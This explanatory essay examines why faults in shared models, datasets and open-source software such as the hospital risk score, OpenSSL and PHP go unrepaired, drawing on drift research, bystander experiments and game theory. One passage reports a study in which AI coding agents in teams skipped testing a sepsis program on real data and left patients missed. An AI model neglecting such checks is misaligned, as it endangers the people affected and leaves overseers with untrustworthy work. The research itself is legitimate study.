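# Who maintains a shared model? Responsibility for drift and stale data across organisations

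## What does maintaining a shared model involve?

Many organisations depend on models and data that they did not build and cannot change. For example, a hospital may buy a risk score along with its records software, and a city may plan its flood defences from a national rainfall dataset. A shared model is a model, dataset or digital twin that several organisations rely on and none of them fully controls. A digital twin is a model of a particular physical system, such as a power grid, that is regularly updated with data from that system. The steward is the person or body that the others expect to keep the shared model correct and current. Maintenance is the work that comes after release, which the steward and the users share.

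In a hypothetical case, a company supplies forty hospitals with a model that identifies patients likely to return as emergencies within a month of going home. Nurses phone the patients with the highest scores. One input is the number of times the patient was in hospital during the past year. In March, three of the hospitals move to a new records system without transferring past admissions, so the count restarts from zero. The field keeps its name and still holds a small whole number, but it now counts only admissions since March. As a result, frail patients get the scores of people who are hardly ever ill.

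The nurses at those three hospitals have fewer calls to make, and in a busy spring none of them objects. If the supplier monitors the scores at all, it monitors the average across forty hospitals, which barely changes. The firm that installed the records system doesn't know the model exists. Each of them has some of the evidence, but nobody is responsible for combining it.

### How a model decays

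Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives. For example, a hospital's average patient might be ten years older after it opens a geriatric ward. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the outcome the model predicts. For example, a new drug might halve the death rate among patients with the same test results. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines both terms using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Data drift, called "feature drift" in the paper, is a change in P(X), the frequency of each kind of input. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the input.

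Stale data were once correct but no longer match the world, as when a directory still lists a clinic that closed last year. The software around a model can also change while the model stays the same. For example, after an update, the program that prepares the inputs might send weights in pounds instead of kilograms. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, input mappings and software dependencies among the places where a change can alter what the user sees.

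A system can stay online and return well-formed answers, without any error message, while its predictions get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a silent failure.

In practice the kinds overlap. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Mayo Clinic runs on all inpatients at two Minnesota hospitals to predict who will need palliative care. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, but the model's training data contained only the old code. The team monitoring the model saw troponin tests become gradually rarer. On the statistics alone, this clerical change looked like data drift. The team's error log also includes model errors after an upgrade of the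 records system and bad morning scores after a database finished its nightly refresh late.

Sharing a model complicates maintenance further because sites differ from one another as well as from their own past. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes drift over time from drift between settings. A model used in forty hospitals is exposed to both, and each hospital changes on its own schedule. Some apparent differences between sites are differences in definition. Two hospitals may use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests, so the model receives what *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls "different variables with the same name". This happened at the three hospitals in the invented case.

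It is also hard to tell from the description of a change whether it will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model for predicting deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one, the researchers detected no shift in the data. When doctors at another hospital ordered two blood tests less often, the data did shift, and for patients with respiratory disease the model's ability to rank who was most at risk fell by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

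### When the condition becomes rarer

A model can also become less useful without any fault in it or in its inputs. Suppose the forty hospitals share a second model, which flags patients who may have a certain infection. Its sensitivity is 90%: it flags 90 of every 100 infected patients. Its specificity is 95%: it stays silent on 95 of every 100 uninfected ones. Write p for the prevalence, the share of patients who have the infection. The share of alarms that are correct is then

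p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

Each hospital checks 1,000 patients a year, and the infection becomes half as common.

| Per hospital and year | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 45 | 47.5 |
| All alarms | 135 | 92.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 66.7% | 48.6% |

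The share of correct alarms has fallen from two in three to slightly under half, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. This meets the formal definitions of both data drift and concept drift, because fewer patients have the inputs typical of infection, and those who do are less likely to be infected.

At one hospital, alarms fall from about eleven a month to about eight, while false alarms stay at roughly four. In a month with eight alarms, staff should expect about five to be correct at the old prevalence and about four at the new one. But even if the infection were as common as before, chance alone would produce four or fewer correct alarms in about a quarter of such months. A hospital that followed up every alarm and kept a tally for a year would have good grounds to suspect that something had changed, but few people keep such a tally without being asked.

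All forty hospitals together produce about 308 alarms a month, enough for a fall in the share of correct alarms from 67% to 49% to be noticeable within the first month. But pooling can hide a change that affects only a few hospitals. If the infection became rarer at only three of them, the pooled share of correct alarms would fall from 66.7% to 65.7%, too small a drop for anyone to investigate. Pooling also requires outcomes, which often arrive late in medicine, so Subasri and colleagues built their monitoring to work without them.

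The effect can be much larger than in this example. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran the same rule for detecting sudden jumps in the price of US stock-index futures on three lists of dates when an official economic announcement might have moved the market. Every date on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar had an announcement, and every detection there was genuine. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of the dates had an announcement and 91% of detections were genuine. On the third list, about one date in ten had an announcement and only 18% of detections were genuine. Someone who had checked the rule on the first two lists and averaged the results would have expected 95.5% of detections to be genuine. Anyone who received only the finished list of events could not have told the genuine ones from the rest.

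The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity stays the same as prevalence changes, but when a disease becomes rarer, the remaining cases may also be milder or harder to spot, which would change sensitivity. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports a similar calculation for a model that recommends biopsies, in which the share of correct recommendations rises from 29% to 95% as the assumed prevalence of cancer rises from 5% to 70%. The paper cautions that these figures do not establish how the model would perform on a different mix of cases.

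### The six tasks

Getting from a fault to a working correction takes six steps, and different people are in a position to take them.

| Task | What it takes | Who is best able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Comparing predictions with what happened, or inputs with earlier inputs | Users, who have the outcomes; the steward, if it can compare sites |
| Report | Telling someone who can act, in enough detail to reproduce the fault | The user who noticed |
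| Decide | Judging whether the fault is real, where it lies and whether a fix is worth its side effects | The steward, with the users who would bear the side effects |
| Fix | Retraining the model, correcting records or remapping an input | Whoever holds the code, the training data or the records |
| Distribute | Getting the corrected version, and word of it, to every user | The steward, or the site that hosts the files |
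| Adopt | Installing the correction, testing it locally and switching over | Each user |

The closest precedent comes from computer security. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out what each role does during discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Only the finder discovers the flaw, and deploying the patch is left to the organisation running the software. The vendor works between them, often with a coordinator who takes in reports and keeps the parties in step without owning the product. The analogy holds less well for drift, because a security flaw is usually the same in every copy and a finder can demonstrate it anywhere. The missing admissions existed at three hospitals out of forty, so the supplier could have tested its own copy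 for a year without finding anything wrong, and it could not have repaired the records itself.

The six tasks can take little effort inside a single institution. Faust and colleagues report that four members of the development team at Mayo Clinic took monthly turns checking the palliative-care model on Mondays and Thursdays. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. When the new troponin code appeared, the same team mapped it to the old input. The team also had a colour scheme for telling clinical staff how far to trust the scores, with red for "do not use". This is one team's account of one model, but it suggests how little effort the work may take when the same team notices a problem, decides what to do and fixes it.

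The research on monitoring mostly assumes such an office. Naveed and colleagues, who reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The first three all fall under noticing in the table, while "respond" alone covers fixing, distributing and adopting. The tools likewise largely automate observation, detection and notification, and leave much of the investigation and response to people. Only nine of the 78 sources that present a tool or method tested it in live use.

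It is not settled who those people should be. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Participants still listed responsibility for monitoring and for remedying incidents as open questions. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

### Four forms of sharing

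Who does each task depends on what the organisations share. When one supplier runs a shared service, it can decide what to change, fix it and distribute the result by itself, and users often adopt the result without doing anything. Reporting is the task most at risk, because the users have the information about outcomes that the supplier needs to make repairs. Rao and colleagues note that developers of general-purpose AI models often do not know how customers use the models unless the customers tell them. Even when users send many reports, the supplier can find them hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company made in March and April 2026 to the software around its models, in a programming assistant and related products. Users complained that the answers had got worse. The company began investigating in early March,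 but at first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Once its engineers had found the causes, they could undo all three changes themselves, the last on 20 April.

The reverse is true of an artefact that users copy, such as a downloadable AI model. The steward may learn of a fault quickly and publish a correction the same day, but adoption is the weak point because corrections to the original do not reach existing copies by themselves. A workshop participant in the report by Rao and colleagues called models with downloadable weights "impossible to retract". Users often have good reasons to keep a fixed copy. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described freezing a version of an input as a common defence against surprise changes by its producer,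 but noted that the frozen version may go stale.

When a public dataset has one steward, correcting errors is probably the task most at risk. Thousands of people may be able to spot a wrong record, and some will report it, though each may assume that someone else already has (psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility). Only the steward can correct the official version. If it loses its staff or its budget, the reports pile up, and corrections that users make to their own copies don't reach anyone else.

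Some shared models combine parts from many parties, such as a planning model of a power grid in which each company describes its own equipment. The hard part of maintaining these models is deciding what to correct. When the whole model disagrees with the real grid, every contributor can blame someone else's component, an instance of what philosophers call the many-hands problem. Sculley and colleagues also point out that improving one component in a system of connected models can make the whole perform worse, because the other components have adapted to its errors. A contributor who refuses to correct a part may therefore be protecting the result, so someone who can see the whole model has to judge whether the correction would help.

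### Users the maintainer does not know about

A team can send a fix only to the users it knows about, and its list of users is often incomplete. Sculley and colleagues, writing about their experience at Google, called the unlisted users "undeclared consumers". A team makes its model's predictions widely accessible or writes them to a log file. Engineers elsewhere, working to a deadline, then feed the predictions into their own system because they are the most convenient signal available. Without access controls, the engineers can do this without asking anyone. Their paper credits the idea to conventional software engineering, where it was called "visibility debt". *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists undeclared consumers among such problems.

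A maintainer cannot report faults to users whom nobody has recorded, although Sculley and colleagues want failures passed on to everyone who builds on a component. Corrections can also harm these users. A system that has learned from a badly calibrated input has adjusted to the error, so correcting the input without notice can make the system's results worse. Any change, even an improvement, can therefore do harm that the maintainer cannot estimate.

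The proposed remedies, access restrictions and strict service agreements, suit a service whose customers need an account. They do little for a file that anyone may download and pass on. Google could in principle have searched its own systems for the hidden connections, but a supplier to forty hospitals has no right to search theirs.

Suppose that in the invented case someone finds the missing admissions, and one of the three hospitals restores them over a weekend. The bed-planning office there bases its forecasts on the model's scores, which it reads from a nightly log. It noticed in April that its forecasts were too low and has been scaling them up since. On Monday the scores return to normal, but the office still scales up its forecast, which is now far too high. The office had no warning because no one else knew it used the log.

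## Why does a fault that many parties can see go unrepaired?

In the invented case of the forty hospitals, suppose that by June several people have noticed something wrong. A nurse wonders why the list of patients to phone has become so short. The bed-planning office is still scaling up its forecasts. An analyst at the supplier notices that patients at three sites suddenly appear very healthy. The old admissions could still be missing at Christmas for any of four reasons.

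| Explanation | What someone involved might say | What would change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | "My part was too small for anyone to blame me." | Giving someone the duty before harm occurs |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "I assumed somebody had reported it." | Learning that nobody has, or that the job is yours |
| Free riding | "I know nobody is doing it, and I'd still rather not pay." | Splitting the cost, or a penalty |
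| Lack of power | "I told them in April. I can't edit the records." | Access, or a route to someone who has it |

The four causes leave different evidence. When responsibility is diffused, nobody reports the fault. When parties free ride, someone has reported the fault and everyone has read the report, but nobody takes on the repair. People without the power to fix a fault may report it repeatedly. The problem of many hands becomes visible last, at the inquiry, when each witness describes a small and reasonable decision.

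Writers on AI often conflate diffusion of responsibility with a lack of power to make repairs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses the heading "diffused responsibility" for both the difficulty of establishing who is liable and that of finding who has the power to put things right. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes responsibility as diffusing when developers look after only the component they control. The distinction matters because a reminder to all staff might cure diffusion but would not help a nurse who has no access to the database.

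### Blame after the harm

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole body collectively, and argued for judging each person's own contribution.

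Under Thompson's tests, as set out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In the invented case, nearly everyone seems to fail one of these tests. The manager who skipped the transfer of old admissions caused the fault but had never heard of the model. The supplier knew that the model needed those admissions but not that three hospitals were changing systems. The nurses saw that the list was short but did not know why.

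Thompson would reject some of these excuses. Ignorance does not excuse negligence, and an official can be responsible even without foreseeing the exact mistake, if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. Hospitals eventually replace their records systems, so a supplier whose model counts past admissions should expect the change. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone else involved.

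Even so, the harm can exceed all the individual faults added together. Skipping a data transfer is a modest fault, and so is not asking about one, but a patient may die at home because no nurse phoned. Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility", which means naming particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers must be both independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these requirements are in tension, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

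Blame for past harm and a duty to act in future can therefore fall on different parties. The supplier did nothing wrong in March, but it may still be the right party to look for restarted counts from April onwards. Identifying the manager who skipped the transfer does not establish who should repair the records. Thompson's proposal is harder to apply across organisations because somebody needs the authority to appoint the overseers. A government has that authority over its own agencies, but nobody has it over forty hospitals and a software company unless they create a body with that power by contract or the law creates one for them.

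The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she listed it alongside three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Model decay is predictable, which is a good reason to schedule checks. But because every model decays, the excuse that bugs are unavoidable is particularly easy for a supplier to extend to drift.

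### How far each party can see

Nissenbaum was writing about software that one vendor assembled and sold. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that the difficulty changes when several organisations each keep running their own part. One of their examples is a home thermostat that takes its data from a national weather service, which collects readings from other people's thermometers. If one of those thermometers fails, the household may notice that the heating is behaving oddly, but it can't see the thermometer, and the thermometer's owner has probably never heard of the household.

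Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a party can see its "accountability horizon". An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with, but often little beyond that. Judging a model's risks requires knowing both how it was built and how it is being used. The builder and the user each know only one of these, so in many cases nobody can judge the risks. When a fault spreads, users may find out only from strange results, and they may struggle to tell where in the chain it began.

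*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. The missing admissions are an example of the third, because the new records system and the model each worked as designed.

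Cobbe and colleagues argue from how the market is organised and do not measure how far along the supply chain real firms can see. They suggest that suppliers could see a step or two further by asking customers what they intend to use a service for, and that tracking the flow of data might reveal more. In the invented case, one step would have been enough, because the supplier deals directly with all forty hospitals and could have asked them to announce any change of records system.

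People also decline to deal with problems they can see. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that their work might cause harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job, usually someone outside their own team. One engineer had built machine-translation demonstrations out of existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, because it belonged to an open-source project. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased output, since any engineer who used his work would know about bias. In his view, final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he saw as facts about how the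 work is divided, not making excuses.

They trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that developers working on one part can ignore how the others work. Another interviewee had no working hours set aside for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Some teams had contractors fill in model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's uses and limits. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions under which AI escapes accountability, cites the interviews for two separate conditions, the dilution of responsibility among teams within one organisation and the lack of clear responsibility between organisations.

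The interview questions were about ethical harms such as bias and military use, not drift or stale data, and 27 interviews cannot show how common the attitude is. Still, the translation engineer's reasoning would apply almost unchanged to an outdated input. Modularity also helps maintenance, since it lets people repair one part without understanding the rest, and Widder and Nafus cite research suggesting that modular software is easier to repair once someone has found the error. One of their suggestions would keep the modules but have each organisation that handles a model add what it has learned to the model card. A hospital could then write that the admissions count restarts when the records system changes, and the other thirty-nine could read it.

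### Waiting for someone else

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life, supposedly with other students, whose voices were in fact recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to come out and report the seizure to an assistant at the end of the corridor.

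Of the 13 students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% reported the fit before the recording cut the victim off, about two minutes after he began to speak. The figure was 62% for the 26 students who believed one other person was listening, and 31% for the 13 who believed four others were. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening.

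The silent students were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that they were still undecided about whether to help. Students also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask staff why they did not report a fault.

Five listeners who each help less often may still be as likely between them to help the victim as a single listener. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they decide independently, Darley and Latané give the probability that at least one helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n. With their figures for the end of the fit, that is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. But the group of five was slower to help. After 45 seconds, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone listener and no chance from the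 group of five.

By these numbers, a crowd mostly delays help, and a short delay would hardly matter for a model that decays over months. But no student who stayed silent for the first three minutes reported the seizure afterwards. If people who notice drift behave the same way, those who do not report it in the first weeks may never do so.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to organisations. Hospitals that share a supplier are like the students in that each knows others have the same model and none can see whether another has complained. But a fault is harder for hospitals to recognise and report. The seizure was unmistakable after about a minute, whereas a slightly shorter phone list could be chance. The student only had to walk down a corridor, whereas a nurse may not know that the supplier exists. The nurse, the ward manager and the IT department must also each decide whether to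 pass the matter on, so a report can be dropped before it leaves the hospital. However, an organisation can write the duty to report into somebody's job description, which the students could not do. The experiment gives good reason to look for diffusion of responsibility among organisations, but its percentages don't show how much of it there is.

### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can also fail to act when each member rationally weighs its own interests. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N hospitals have noticed the same fault, and a single report is enough to get it fixed. The fix is worth b to each hospital, whoever reports. Reporting takes staff time worth c to the hospital that does it, and c is less than b. Each hospital decides whether to report without knowing what the others will choose.

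A lone hospital will report, because b − c is better than nothing. When there are several, each would prefer another to do it. Let q be the probability that any one hospital stays silent. A hospital that reports gets b − c for certain. A hospital that stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, so on average it gets b × (1 − q^(N−1)). If reporting were the better choice, everyone would report, and each could then save the trouble. If silence were better, everyone would be silent, and each would then do better by reporting. The balance holds only where the two are equal:

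b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N parties stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), where q is the probability that any one party stays silent, c is the cost of reporting and b is the value of the fix. If reporting costs a fifth of what the fix is worth, the probability that nobody reports the fault is 4% with two parties and about 17% with ten.

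| Hospitals that noticed | Chance that a given hospital reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Each extra hospital is one more that might report the fault, but it also makes the others less likely to report, and the net effect is a higher chance that none does. That chance never exceeds c/b, here 20%. Reducing the burden of reporting, c, therefore helps however many hospitals there are. If c falls by half, the chance that none of forty hospitals reports drops from 19% to 9%. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, reaches a similar conclusion about backup staff, finding that assigning more people to a task that any of them could do alone can make the system less reliable, because each relies on the others.

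The seizure experiment does not show this rise in the chance that nobody acts, but its groups were too small to rule one out. The model assumes that one report is enough, which is often untrue of drift. When users complained about Anthropic's programming assistant in 2026, the company at first struggled to tell their complaints from ordinary grumbling. The model also gives each party only one chance to report, whereas hospitals can wait, see that nothing has happened and then report.

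Suppose the burden of reporting a fault equals 10% of the benefit for one hospital and 40% for another. In the balanced solution, each hospital stays silent just often enough to leave the other indifferent between reporting and staying silent. Oddly, this means the hospital with the lighter burden stays silent 40% of the time and the other only 10%. People probably don't behave like this. If everyone can see that one hospital has a data team with time to spare, they will most likely expect that hospital to report the fault.

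That expectation can itself get the fault reported, because the game has other stable solutions in which one particular hospital always reports and the rest never do. If all forty know that the job belongs to the hospital with the data team, that hospital does best by reporting and the others do best by leaving it alone. Nobody needs to threaten it with a penalty, as long as the fix is worth more to it than the effort of reporting.

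### Naming one party

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both, so they had to choose what to sacrifice. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same underlying model.

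The teams' programs generally missed more sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they found it, which may help explain that model's gap.

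Srinivasan and colleagues then found that neither telling every coder it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. Requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the manager did no better. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, slightly more than the 24-point gap between a single agent and a team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points. The safety lead alone was less dependable on two of the models.

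To see whether diffusion explained the gap, the researchers compared runs in which agents had tested, discovered and tried to fix problems to the same extent. The single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This suggests that diffusion may explain the gap, but these behaviours were not randomly assigned, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome beforehand, although it had to quote evidence for everything it marked. The link between these behaviours and the results was much weaker in another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. All five models were made by Anthropic.

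Assigning the duty to one coder changed a lot, whereas assigning it to every coder changed little, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. But the safety lead received authority along with the duty, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The agents also shared a workspace and a manager, whereas hospitals can't open and correct each other's files.

### Preferring that someone else pays

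Free riding can continue even when everyone knows that the model needs monthly checks and that nobody is doing them, because each party may still prefer to wait for another party to do them. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models a system in which each party chooses how much effort to put in by weighing its own benefit from reliability against the burden of its own effort. The outcome in this model depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

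In the case Varian calls total effort, reliability depends on the sum of what everyone does. Noticing drift often works this way, because each hospital that compares predictions with outcomes adds to the same pool of evidence. Suppose that x units of checking leave a probability of e^(−x) that a fault goes unnoticed, that one unit costs 1, and that catching the fault is worth 10 to each of forty hospitals. A hospital deciding for itself stops when another unit would bring it less than 1, which happens when the probability of missing the fault falls to 10%. After that, none of the other thirty-nine has reason to add more. If the forty decided together, catching the fault would be worth 400 to them, and they would keep checking until the probability of missing it fell to 0.25%.

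In Varian's model, the hospital with the most at stake relative to its costs does all the checking. This extreme result comes from the simple form of the payoffs, and real groups are rarely so lopsided. The wrong party may also end up doing the work. Suppose the supplier could check at half a large hospital's cost but would gain only a quarter as much. The hospital has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, so it does the checking, even though the group would save money if the supplier did it.

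Fixing the fault is closer to what Varian calls the "best shot" case, where only the greatest single effort counts. Once somebody has written a good correction for the admissions field, a second, slightly worse one adds nothing. Here too, one party does the work and the others benefit.

Weakest link is the opposite case, in which reliability depends on whoever does least. Adoption can work like this. Suppose the supplier wants to replace the admissions field with one that also records when counting began, but can't retire the old field until every hospital has switched. The hospital with the least to gain relative to its costs then determines when the old field can be retired. Extra effort by the other thirty-nine is wasted, and they might do better to pay for the last hospital's upgrade. When costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include both an enthusiast, who helps in the total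 effort case, and a straggler, who hurts in the weakest link case.

A party that can announce its position first may be able to commit itself to doing nothing, as a supplier in effect does when its standard contract excludes monitoring. Varian shows that when reliability depends on the parties' total effort, it is never higher when they choose in turn than when they choose at the same time. It is sometimes lower, because a party that cares a great deal can hold back and leave the job to one that cares less.

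Varian also considers which penalties would lead the parties to make the right amount of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost should be charged for everyone else's losses. That rule generally fails when reliability depends on the weakest link, so a court would instead have to set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it. Existing law may require something different.

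### Seeing a fault without the power to repair it

A fault can also go unrepaired when nobody is reluctant to fix it. Thompson observes that people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. Cobbe and colleagues describe the same split in AI services. The organisations using a model are closest to its problems, but they generally can't influence its design and often can't inspect it. They also have little leverage, because a provider with thousands of customers depends only slightly on each one, while a customer may depend on the provider for its daily work.

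Some of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed met this problem inside their own companies. One engineer watched videos that a client had sent for what it called "object tracking". They showed garment workers working from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. She may have been the only person on the project who had looked at the footage. Nobody on her team wanted the project, but they gave it low priority rather than object openly, and the client eventually pulled away. Another interviewee learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

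Letting everyone who notices a fault repair it would be a mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that stays within its assigned task is often behaving sensibly, since acting on its own initiative can also cause harm. The same is true of organisations. If the bed-planning office could have edited the model's scores in April, it would probably have scaled them up, and the nurses would have been phoning patients from a list adjusted to correct the bed forecast.

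## What happens when widely used open-source software has too few maintainers?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change, usually for free. A bank, a web shop and a ministry can all run the same program without telling its maintainers, the people who review proposed changes and publish new versions. The forty hospitals could each see only part of their problem, but users of open-source software can inspect all the code, and those with the skill can write a fix. Only the maintainers can add that fix to the official version, though, and there are often very few of them.

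Making code public does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL encrypted much of the world's web traffic, and the faulty code had been public for about two years. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies depended on it.

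Twelve years later a similar emergency struck PHP, a programming language for websites. This time the developers had known about the fault for two years.

### A fault that the developers had found

PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, according to *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), a post by OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security. The PHP security team and the PHP Foundation share responsibility for keeping PHP secure. The team receives reports of flaws and decides what to do about them. The foundation, a nonprofit funded by donations and grants, pays some of the team's members, but the team runs independently (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026).

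In 2024 the PHP Foundation arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years, with money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The auditors found 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications, according to the Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

While fixing one of those issues, a developer working for the Foundation found signs of another fault, in how PHP handles a request that uses up its allotted memory. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Somebody worked out in theory how an attacker might exploit the fault, but nobody found a practical way to do it, and flaws with obvious effects took priority.

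The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have stopped some existing programs from working, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions, the add-ons that outside developers write for PHP. The team worked by consensus, and its members feared the consequences of choosing the wrong fix. Work stopped and restarted for months.

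According to the Foundation, the team did a good deal of work on the fault but never shipped a fix. Press reports have simplified this. Greig (2026), for example, wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials took no action in 2024.

In July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. Twelve days later, on 11 August, one of its researchers reported a fault that an attacker could use to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported a further way to exploit it on 24 August. From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock. On 21 October, ten weeks after Calif's report,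 the PHP project released versions that repaired this fault and a second, related one.

### Why nobody chose a fix

The developer who found the fault in 2024 spoke up instead of waiting for somebody else to do so. The security team knew about the fault and had the power to change the code. Free riding helps to explain why the team was so small, but the team had several possible repairs and had not decided to use any of them.

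The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. The Foundation is not neutral, since it asks companies for money in the same post and does not run the team whose decision process it criticises. Still, the events fit both explanations. After 11 August, more people worked on the problem and there was much less doubt about how serious it was, and the project shipped a fix within ten weeks. Because both changed at once, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

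A simple calculation shows why the decision rule matters. Suppose a team is considering three fixes, and each member has a 70% chance of finding any given fix acceptable, whatever the others think.

| Members | A given fix satisfies everyone | At least one of three fixes satisfies everyone | A given fix satisfies a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% | 84% |
| 7 | 8% | 23% | 87% |

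If everyone has to agree, adding members makes a decision less likely, so money for extra experts could have made the deadlock worse unless the team also changed its rule. Under majority voting, adding members makes a decision more likely. Real teams do better than the table suggests, because members persuade one another and consensus often means only that nobody objects strongly. But a team that needs consensus keeps the faulty code whenever its members cannot agree on a replacement, even if they would all prefer any of the three fixes to none.

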